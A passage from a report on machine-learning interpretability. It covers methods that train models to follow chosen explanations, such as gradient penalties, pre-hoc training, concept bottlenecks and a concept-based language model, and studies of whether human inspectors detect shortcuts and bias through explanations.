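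Sokol and Vogt argue that calling a model readable makes no sense without saying who the reader is. A linear model with only a few terms is no help to a reader if its inputs are numbers that a neural network computed. A small decision tree is clear to an engineer, but other people misread it. Sokol and Vogt cite a finding that people tend to think the first question in a tree is the most important, which isn't always true. For example, the first question might be whether a loan applicant is a new customer, with loans then going to new customers who earn over £31,000 and existing ones who earn over £30,000. Income alone decides nearly every case, because the first question matters only for people who earn between the two figures.

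One remedy is to use a program to extract the relevant information from the model. For example, it could find the rule in a large tree that applied to a particular applicant, or the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. This blurs the line between pre hoc and post hoc explanation, since the program produces its account after training. The account is true of the model because it comes directly from the model's structure, but it can still miss a fault because it covers only part of the model. An inspector who reads the extracted rules for ten applicants from the south of the city may never learn that the tree penalises applicants from the north.

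## Training a model to follow an explanation chosen in advance

Short sums and rule lists are of little use for photographs or ordinary text, which usually require a deep network. Developers can still influence what the network relies on by changing its loss, the number that training minimizes by adjusting the network's parameters. The loss usually measures only how wrong the predictions are, but developers can add a term that grows when the network departs from an explanation they chose beforehand. That explanation might be a list of inputs for the network to ignore, a readable model for it to agree with, or a set of named concepts for it to compute its predictions from.

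### Penalising reliance on irrelevant inputs

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained networks to avoid relying on inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant. They used gradient explanations because training recomputes each example's explanation many times, and gradients are quick to compute. A gradient explanation of one handwritten digit took 0.000045 seconds, compared with 1.54 seconds for LIME.

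The person's marks form a table *A*, where *A*ₙᵢ is 1 if input *i* should not matter for example *n*, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

loss = prediction error + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ [ *A*ₙᵢ × ∂/∂*x*ₙᵢ Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ ]² + λ₂ Σ θ²

where *p*ₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class *k* for example *n*. The middle term is zero if tiny changes to the marked inputs leave the probabilities alone, and λ₁ sets how much this matters. The last term is a routine one that keeps the parameters θ small.

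Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because even a relevant input can have a small gradient when the network's prediction is already confident. They also left the inputs marked irrelevant in the data, since the annotator may be wrong.

One test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a corner of each image. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network's accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained without the squares.

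In another test, the researchers attached measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours, so that the species of flower indicated the diagnosis. A network trained on these records was 92% accurate, but only 81% accurate when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. When they marked the flower measurements as irrelevant during training, the network's accuracy was almost the same with or without them. LIME would not have revealed this shortcut, because the only input it identified as important was one of the tumour measurements.

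These experiments depended on somebody knowing what to mark. The penalty's weight, λ₁, is also hard to choose, because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, which usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error.

When nobody knows which inputs to mark, they propose training a network, marking the inputs with the largest gradients, training another network that has to avoid those inputs, and repeating the process. An expert can then choose among several accurate networks that rely on different inputs, which amounts to exploring part of the Rashomon set. On the digits, the second network already reached normal accuracy, although nobody had marked the squares. Some later networks went back to using the squares.

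The penalty also has a loophole, because it applies to slopes rather than to the effect of a real change. Suppose the bank marks the postcode as irrelevant, and its network learns to add this amount to each applicant's score:

−30 × (3*N*² − 2*N*³)

This is 0 for applicants outside the north (*N* = 0) and −30 for northerners (*N* = 1). Its slope is −180 × *N*(1 − *N*), which is zero at both values. No real applicant has an *N* between 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero and the gradient explanation shows no influence of the postcode, yet every northerner still loses 30 points. Training might never produce this curve, but the curve could help the model fit the bank's records, in which a northern postcode does predict default.

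Some later methods make the explanation part of the calculation. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, describe image networks that compute a weight for every pixel, multiply each pixel by its weight and add up the results:

output = *a* + Σ πᵢ(*x*) × *z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is a pixel and πᵢ(*x*) is the weight the network gives it after processing the whole image *x*. The weights are the explanation, and the output comes directly from them. Developers can also train the weights to match a person's outline of the object, and even a few outlined images improve the explanations.

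### Pulling a black box towards a readable model

Marking inputs one at a time is impractical if the bank has a whole readable model that it would like its network to follow. Acun and Nasraoui, in *In-Training Explainability Frameworks*, use such a model as the training target. In what they call pre-hoc training, they first fit a readable model *g* and then train the black box *f* to minimise

loss = prediction error of *f* + λ₁ × JS(*f*, *g*) + λ₂ Σ θ²

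JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If *m* is the average of the two sets, then

JS(*f*, *g*) = ½ Σ *f* log(*f*/*m*) + ½ Σ *g* log(*g*/*m*)

where each sum runs over the possible outcomes. If the black box gives an applicant an 80% chance of repaying and the readable model gives 60%, the divergence is about 0.024. It is zero when the two agree exactly and can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

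In their other version, co-hoc training, both models learn at the same time. The loss also includes the prediction error of *g*, and each model moves towards the other.

Acun and Nasraoui tested both on 10,459 applications for credit secured on a home. The readable model was a logistic regression with few terms, and the black box was a factorisation machine, which adds the effects of pairs of inputs to a weighted sum.

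| | AUC | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | 0.762 | – |
| Black box, ordinary training | 0.770 | 0.773 |
| Black box, pre-hoc training | 0.770 | 0.845 |
| Black box, co-hoc training | 0.774 | 0.857 |

Fidelity here is also an AUC, but it compares one model's ranking of the applicants with the other model's decisions instead of the real outcomes. A fidelity of 0.845 means that when one model accepts one applicant and refuses another, the second model ranks the accepted applicant higher 84.5% of the time. The test set had only about 1,000 applications, so the small differences in AUC may be luck, but the rise in fidelity is much larger.

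A refused applicant would still get reasons that describe the readable model, not the black box that made the decision. Even perfect fidelity would not fix this, because the loss compares only the two models' outputs. If the readable model penalises the northern branch and the black box penalises the northern postcode, they can agree about every customer, like the bank's two rules in the previous section. Their divergence would then be zero, even though the explanation would be wrong for every customer.

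Raising λ₁ brings the two models' outputs closer together but can remove the reason for using a black box. On a set of a million film ratings, ordinary training gave the black box an AUC of 0.808, compared with 0.788 for the readable model. Pre-hoc training with λ₁ = 1 raised fidelity to 0.986, but the black box's AUC fell to 0.790, barely above the readable model's. On the home-loan data, the black box's whole advantage was 0.008, and many lenders would probably do better to use the logistic regression itself, as Rudin recommends.

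### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck puts the readable part inside the network, so there is no second model to disagree with. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. One part of the network turns the input *x* into values for a list of named concepts *c*, and another part, usually a weighted sum, turns those values into the prediction *y*:

*x* → *c* → *y*

loss = error in *y* + λ × error in *c*

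The second term requires people to label the training examples with the right concepts. For example, the bank could label customers' account statements for "regular salary" and "frequent overdrafts" and train a network on them. The network would give each customer a value between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the score would be a weighted sum of these values. An inspector could read the weights, or correct a concept the network got wrong and see how the score changed.

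But a value between 0 and 1 can hold more information than a yes or a no. Suppose two customers both have a regular salary, and the network gives 0.99 to the one from the south and 0.96 to the one from the north. If the score is

score = 1,000 × regular salary − 950

then the southerner scores 40 and the northerner 10. The bank lends at 20 or above, so only the southerner gets the loan. Both values round to "yes", so the network has identified the concept correctly every time, and the explanation blames the northerner's salary. In fact the salary value is carrying the postcode.

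This is concept leakage, in which a named concept carries information beyond what its name describes. The concept labels do little to prevent it. Under the usual measure of error, −log(value), giving the northerner 0.96 instead of 0.99 adds only about 0.03 to the error, and it lets the network predict the bank's past defaults better.

To fix this, Koh and colleagues trained the two parts separately and gave the second part the human labels as input, which are exactly 0 or 1. The second part then never learns to attach a hidden meaning to the difference between 0.96 and 0.99, but it also isn't trained on the imperfect values it will receive in use.

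### Splitting a language model's scores

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, applies the same idea to text. Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give a score to every token they might write. In an ordinary model, the last step multiplies an activation vector *h* by a list of numbers *W*ᵧ for each token *y*. Madsen and colleagues insert a concept module just before this step. It divides *h* into contributions from 33,732 named concepts, contributions from 101,196 unnamed ones that the model finds for itself, and a remainder ε:

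score of *y* = Σ *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *W*ᵧ) + Σ *u*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ · *W*ᵧ) + ε · *W*ᵧ

Here *k*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how active named concept *i* is, and *K*ᵢ is its direction, which training also sets. *u*ⱼ and *U*ⱼ are the same quantities for unnamed concept *j*. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one token.

Suppose such a model is completing the sentence "The loan application was", and its scores for two possible tokens split as follows (the numbers are invented):

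| | "refused" | "approved" |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| Mortgage lending | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Formal tone | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| All unnamed concepts | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Remainder | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Total score | 4.0 | 3.0 |

If credit history has an activity of 0.5, it adds 0.5 × 4.2 = 2.1 to the score for "refused", where 4.2 is the product of its direction with the numbers for "refused". "Refused" leads by one point, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as "approved". Without credit history, "refused" would score 1.9 and "approved" 2.6, making "approved" about twice as likely. An inspector can work this out from the table without running the model again.

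The columns always add up, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over. If the concept values were random, the remainder would change to compensate, the total would still be 4.0, and the model would output the same word. An exact split is therefore no evidence that the concepts matter. Whether they matter depends on whether training has made the remainder small.

Madsen and colleagues train for this with several additional terms:

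loss = prediction error + concept error + reconstruction error + overlap

Concept error measures how closely the named concepts match labels on the training text. Reconstruction error makes the unnamed concepts account for what the named ones leave out, and the overlap term discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. Training also randomly drops part of the remainder, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't depend on the remainder too heavily.

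The researchers tried removing the remainder from a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, so they kept the remainder.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces explanations that meet five conditions:

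- *Nativeness.* The quantities in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output.
- *Agreement.* The explanation predicts, to within a stated error, how the output would change if someone changed one of those quantities.
- *Validity.* The changes used to test this are of a kind the model met in training.
- *Interpretation.* The description of each quantity is an accurate account of what it represents.
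- *Coverage.* The explained quantities account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

This definition is narrower than the one in the rest of this report, where a person must be able to read the model's own workings. Madsen and colleagues say that they don't claim people can understand the whole of Steerling-8B. The concepts explain only how *h* becomes a choice of token, and the 32 layers that compute *h* are as opaque as those in any other language model. In the loan example, an inspector would learn that credit history counted against the applicant but not what in the application had activated that concept.

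Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients to trace an output back to the input. Their baseline is a special token that means "nothing is known here". This token appeared many times in Steerling-8B's training, because the model learned to write by filling in hidden tokens. The baseline therefore satisfies the validity condition much better than greying out part of a photograph does. However, the method also evaluates the model on blends of the special token and the real one, which no training text contained.

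Validity was harder to achieve for the concepts. After the main stage of training, the researchers tried to steer the model towards a concept by adding its direction to the activations. For about a third of the concepts, this had no effect at any strength they tried, because training had not included such changes. They then added short periods of training on this operation. A language model rated how strongly the target concept appeared in the text on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average rose from 1.07 to 1.25.

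For coverage, Madsen and colleagues take the absolute size of each part of a token's score and calculate

(named + unnamed) / (named + unnamed + remainder)

For "refused" in the example above, coverage is (2.6 + 1.0) / 4.0 = 0.90. Steerling-8B averaged 0.85 after its main training and 0.89 in its final version. But unnamed concepts count as much as named ones. If the named concepts had contributed 0.2 to "refused" and the unnamed ones 3.4, coverage would still be 0.90, though the inspector could read almost none of the explanation. A figure for the named concepts alone would be more useful.

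### Where the concept names come from

Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas to label a trillion tokens, which is too many to label by hand. Atlas divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model described each passage with 10 to 15 free-form tags. Atlas then grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The resulting library of concepts ranges from broad topics to tones of voice. The researchers then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to the about 11 billion passages in the full training text.

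The labels are noisy. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how clearly each assigned concept was present in new passages, and the average was 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present". The labels are also incomplete, so a missing label doesn't mean that the concept is absent. Each label applies to a whole passage, so the model being trained has to learn which tokens express the concept.

Language models are good at inventing plausible names, so Madsen and colleagues also ran a human study. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in its passages. Nine people saw only these words. They made up a name for each list they were given and rated how well it formed a recognisable concept. The raters judged 55% of the lists recognisable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent.

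For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a subject catalogue | 2.08 |

Atlas evidently names groups of passages at least as well as people do from the same word lists. But the words came from the labelled training text, not from Steerling-8B. The study supports the claim that "credit history" is a good name for a set of passages. It does not show whether the quantity labelled "credit history" in Steerling-8B represents the same thing, which is what the interpretation condition concerns.

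### How far the conditions deal with leakage

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge leakage and classify it as a failure of interpretation. Their example is a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. The first three conditions can all hold for such a concept even though its name is wrong, because the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone turns the concept down.

However, none of the four reported measures would detect this problem directly. Concept error shows whether the "sports" value is high in passages about sport, but that value can also carry information about gender. The overlap measure compares named concepts with unnamed ones, so it can't detect information hidden entirely within a named concept, and it only detects linear relationships. Coverage counts leaked information as explained. The remaining measure checks which tokens a concept's direction makes more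 likely, and a small shift in the concept's value wouldn't change that direction.

Their main protection is a partial version of Koh and colleagues' remedy. At the start of training, the researchers always replaced the model's own values for the named concepts with the correct labels before the final step. They gradually reduced this to half the time, then to zero during a later stage of training on 150 billion tokens. Reducing it gave the model practice with its own values but removed the protection. As they acknowledge, when the model uses its own values, training it to predict words can add extra information to them. It is unclear how much extra information leaked into Steerling-8B's concept values during the later stage.

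### What the concepts cost

To find out whether concepts make a model less capable, Madsen and colleagues trained many small models with and without the concept module, and compared how quickly their errors fell as computation increased. They tested both ordinary models that predict the next token and models that fill in hidden tokens. They conclude that the module reduces capability by a small amount that stays the same with scale. One reason is that the concept library stays the same size while the rest of the model grows, so the module's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B.

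Larger models also did better on all four interpretability measures. The trend in the small models predicted a coverage of 0.915 for Steerling-8B, which reached 0.876 before its final stage of training.

The evidence for a fixed overhead is weaker than this summary suggests. Madsen and colleagues say their experiments cover three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets they list for small models with concepts differ by a factor of only 31. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. Madsen and colleagues also don't compare it with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model that lacks the module, which would measure the overhead directly.

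They compare it instead with six other open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% across seven standard tests. The other models ranged from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B and averaged 57.8%, so Steerling-8B scored about 11% lower in relative terms. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, while five of the other models averaged 45.4%, a wider relative gap of 26%.

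The comparison can't show how much of this gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in computation and training text. For example, Steerling-8B's main training included little mathematics or code. The comparison does show that a language model with a concept module can be useful, but not that a much larger one would match the best models of its size.

### Inspecting an explanation that training has shaped

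Training on explanations can improve a model, but it also affects what an inspector can learn from them. Ross and colleagues reason that if an explanation describes a model faithfully, forcing the explanation to change should also change the model's behaviour. But the bank's curve for postcodes shows how the explanation can change while the behaviour stays the same.

In the earlier invented example, 20 of 100 models used a shortcut, and ordinary inspection passed 80 models, 8 of which were faulty. Suppose the shortcut is the postcode, and the developers retrain all 100 models with a penalty on its gradient. Fifteen of the faulty models stop using the postcode. The other five still use it, but learn a curve that is flat wherever there are real applicants. The postcode gradient is now zero in every model, so all 100 pass inspection and 5% of them are faulty. The training was worthwhile because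 it removed more faults than inspection had, but inspecting the gradients afterwards can't separate the sound models from the faulty ones. Switching each applicant's postcode and comparing the scores would expose all five.

Ross and colleagues' own evidence avoids this problem. To show that their method works, they test the networks on digits with random grey squares and on tumour records without the flower measurements, and the penalty used neither set of data during training.

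How much an inspector can learn from an explanation depends largely on how far the developers fixed it in advance. The bank chose the form of its rule but not the weights, so the 30-point penalty could still come as a surprise. Similarly, Steerling-8B's training does not reward the contributions for looking sensible, so an inspector would learn something if a concept about someone's nationality raised the score of "refused". The concept values, by contrast, were trained to match their names, so a value that looks right in ordinary text is weaker evidence that the name is complete.

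Three of the four measures of interpretability that Madsen and colleagues report have the same weakness. They correspond closely to terms in the loss, so measuring them on new text can show that the training generalised, but not that its objective was the right one. For the fourth, a language model judges whether the tokens that each concept's direction makes most likely fit the concept's name. Madsen and colleagues point out that they didn't train for this directly, so the score of 3.73 out of 5 after the main training is fairly independent evidence. However, the later steering exercises trained concepts to make their typical words more likely, which is close to what this test measures, so the final score of 3.81 is less independent.

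Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that an explanation should come before the prediction and feed directly into it, because otherwise even a built-in explanation may be only a rationalisation produced alongside the answer. They also criticise concept labels as subjective and inconsistent. But their design can meet its training target for the wrong reason. In their example, a network is trained to put its weights on the pixels of a cat pictured beside a litter box. The network still computes those weights from the whole picture, so their size could depend on the litter box. To check for this, Lobet and Chiaromonte suggest blanking out everything the explanation leaves out and running the network again. If the explanation changes, it depended on the background.

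The same approach would test a concept for leakage. The bank could take applications from people with regular salaries, change only the postcode, and record the value for "regular salary" each time. If the model multiplies that value by 1,000 when calculating the score, a drop from 0.99 to 0.96 changes the score by 30 points, so the test has to measure the score as well.

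## Whether people who inspect explanations find the faults

An accurate explanation exposes a fault only if the reader recognises the fault. Inspectors have found serious faults this way, but their discoveries don't show how many they missed. Researchers can estimate that by planting a fault in a model, showing people an explanation and counting how many object. Inspections in these experiments fail for three reasons: the explanation doesn't show the fault, the inspector doesn't notice it, or the inspector notices it and makes up a good reason for it.

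### Faults that inspection found in real systems

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers that did very well on it, a deep network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score backwards through its calculations and divides it among the pixels to make a heatmap. For pictures of horses, the deep network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's often marked the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

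The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's output for "horse" but hardly affected the deep network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

Nobody had planted this shortcut, and test scores had not revealed it, but it was easy to find once someone looked at heatmaps. The tag is visible and plainly not part of a horse, and an inspector who looks at ten random horse photographs has an 89% chance of seeing the tag at least once.

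The deep network also had a fault, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes of object. The network accepts only square images, so other images need padding at the borders. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers discovered this only when they looked at groups of similar heatmaps that a program had put together. The program used only the heatmaps, so the evidence was already in them when the researchers looked through them by hand.

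In 2020, several research groups reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from publications and websites, and their negative images came from a single American hospital's collection of 112,120. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two collections to predict the disease. They lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

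Heatmaps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the letters marking the left or right side of the body. The letters had a different style in each collection. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds far less.

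These researchers already had reason to suspect a shortcut because of how the data had been assembled and the poor results elsewhere, and the heatmaps helped them work out which shortcut it was. Testing at other hospitals might not expose every shortcut, because networks could still detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam there. A network that relied on either could keep some of its accuracy without detecting the disease.

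Specialists in explanation methods made both discoveries and followed up with experiments on the images. Neither study measured how often such specialists miss a fault or report one in a sound model.

### When the explanation doesn't show the fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately built faulty models so that they knew what a correct explanation would show. In one test, they trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands by stage of development, with a hospital's tag added to every training image from the pre-puberty group. To check each network, they added the tag to X-rays it had placed in other groups. They called the network faulty if its prediction changed to pre-puberty more than 85% of the time, and sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

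Next they compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. On their scale, identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. Plain gradient heatmaps gave these results for the hand X-rays and for a similar test on photographs of dogs:

| | Hand X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, image with tag | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Sound model, image with tag | 0.56 | 0.76 |

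The heatmaps of both the faulty and the sound models marked the tag, and on the dog photographs the sound model's heatmaps were closer to the ideal. An inspector who rejected every model whose heatmap marked a tag would therefore reject many sound ones.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) found something similar in sound recordings. The researchers added coughs to recordings of speech so that a model would rely on them to recognise the speaker's emotion. The explanations located the coughs well, with an AUC of 0.92. But in the example they describe, the explanation for a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance. That explanation may be correct, because a model trained on few coughs can react to one without having learned a shortcut. An inspector would then have to judge how strong a reaction must be to indicate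 a shortcut.

A heatmap can't highlight the tag if none of the inspector's images contains it. On hand X-rays without tags, the gradient heatmaps of faulty and sound models did differ, with a similarity of 0.37. The similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps barely change when researchers randomise a network's weights. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of models that use a shortcut with explanations of models that don't, and argues that some post hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts. These differences are encouraging, but an inspector usually has only one model and may not find the fault without another to compare it with.

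The four heatmap methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested were least useful when the shortcut was a blurred background, which all four struggled to reveal. A heatmap can highlight the background, but it can't show that the model is responding to the blur. Similarly, highlighted patches can't explain a classifier that reacts to a sepia tint.

They also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw heatmaps made with SmoothGrad, and others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has chosen, such as stripes. The median ratings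 were:

| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who weren't warned, and that only TCAV worked for people who were. This is right if success means rejecting the faulty model, since only one of the faulty model's ratings is below the middle of the scale. But among people who weren't warned, those who saw heatmaps or TCAV results rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, and those who saw no explanation did not, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. One point is weak evidence, though, because people who were warned but saw no explanation rated the faulty model a point higher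 than the sound one.

The result for TCAV makes sense, because TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if someone thinks of hospital tags. People did discover an unsuspected shortcut in the horse photographs, but the shortcut was visible, appeared in many pictures and stood out as soon as a heatmap marked it.

### When the inspector doesn't notice the fault

People can also miss a fault that is in plain view. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula, a weighted sum that added $350,000 for each bathroom. One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because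 it added so much for each bathroom, which people with the formula could see on the screen.

In the first experiment, people who saw a formula with only two inputs best predicted the model's outputs. But on the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula corrected the model's price less than people who saw only its predictions. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In the third, everyone estimated the prices before learning about the model, and the difference disappeared.

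Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't see it. Participants who got the message corrected the model more, and seeing the formula made no significant difference to how much they corrected it.

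The participants used a model to price apartments, whereas an inspector has to decide whether a model is fit for use at all. The formula helped with that decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They point out that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box.

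A more recent experiment asked people about the model itself, and clearer explanations helped. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people, mostly non-experts, seven decisions by a model that recommended loans. The original model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The researchers tested six kinds of chart from popular explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME, and standardised the underlying scores so that people's reactions depended on the chart's design.

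People understood the model best with LIME's bar charts. They understood it much less well with ceteris-paribus plots, which show how the output changes with one input but leave readers to work out how much each input matters. People who saw these plots perceived the least bias and trusted the model most. When the researchers added explicit figures to the plots, people understood the model better, perceived more bias and trusted it less.

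In another comparison, some people saw explanations of the biased model and others saw explanations of a model trained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. The original husky and wolf experiment had no such comparison with a sound model. Perceived bias was 0.33 standard deviations lower for the fairer model, and trust was 0.44 higher. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the biased-model group would report more bias than a random person from the other group only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups' ratings did not differ. Some participants called the fairer model discriminatory simply because its inputs included sex and age.

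Kaufman and colleagues then kept the biased model and changed only the chart. Compared with a simplified chart, a busier one with ceteris-paribus plots reduced perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations and raised trust by 0.20. Chart design affected perceived bias nearly as much as whether the model was fair. A developer could exploit this to help a biased model pass inspection without falsifying any numbers.

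Explanations that have nothing to do with the model can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments, including one with pictures of huskies and wolves, in which people learned to predict a classifier's answers. Some saw real explanations, some saw none, and some saw heatmaps that marked whatever was visually striking. People who saw these heatmaps predicted the classifier's answers less well than people who saw no explanation.

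Programs can do some of the noticing, as they did with the aeroplanes. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a system that cuts out the parts of recordings that best explain a classifier's decisions. Several audio models describe these clips in words, and a language model lists the recurring concepts. In the paper's tests, the system reliably uncovered shortcuts, such as a classifier's reliance on laughter to detect applause. An inspector still has to decide whether "laughter" on the list is a fault, and could easily think of a reason it isn't, since audiences often laugh and clap in the same recording.

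### When the inspector explains the fault away

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company inspect a model that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had a GAM and five had SHAP charts of a black box. The researchers had prepared six problems that data scientists meet in their work. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38.

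Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were three names for the same category. On average, the participants found between two and three of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

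Some participants saw the jump and accepted it. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared averages in the dataset, found that they matched the SHAP chart, and said that nothing was wrong. This check could not have exposed the problem, because the false ages were in the data too.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw the real charts, and others saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as the others. Few people in either group expressed suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

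Their written answers suggest that this happened because a reader can usually find a story to fit the chart, as Selbst and Barocas warned. One participant looked at a scrambled chart for a married, white, college-educated person with a full-time job and wrote that the prediction of a high income "makes actual sense". Another, who saw a real chart, thought it was correct for the model to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit.

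The survey detected no difference in people's willingness to deploy the model with real and scrambled charts, though there may have been a difference too small for it to detect. More experienced participants were less likely to accept the scrambled charts. Still, the results suggest that asking people whether an explanation looks reasonable can give a more encouraging answer than asking what they would do with the model.

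### Readable models compared with post hoc explanations

The same survey compared people who read a GAM with people who read SHAP charts of a black box. The two models were about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904 on the test set). GAM readers answered more factual questions about the charts correctly, were more confident that they understood them, and found the task less demanding. Among people shown scrambled charts, GAM readers were also rightly less confident in the model than SHAP readers.

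This gives only modest support to Rudin's preference for readable models. When the charts were scrambled, people who used the GAM were no less willing to deploy the model than people who used SHAP. The two tools also draw their charts differently, and Kaufman and colleagues found that design alone can change how well people understand a model, so the GAM's advantage may come partly from clearer charts. A fairer test would use the same style of chart for both.

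The experiments with apartment prices don't settle this question, because they compared a readable formula with a black box that had no explanation. There is even less evidence about concept bottlenecks. Furby et al. (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found no earlier work showing whether people understand them better than ordinary networks. They also found none showing that people and models make better decisions together when the people can correct the concepts.

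### Doctors and other experts

Most of these participants had no special knowledge of the subject that the model dealt with. A doctor who sees a heatmap of a chest X-ray knows which parts ought to matter, and might be harder to fool. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial of this. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the model's predictions were deliberately biased. Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. With one, their accuracy was:

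| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

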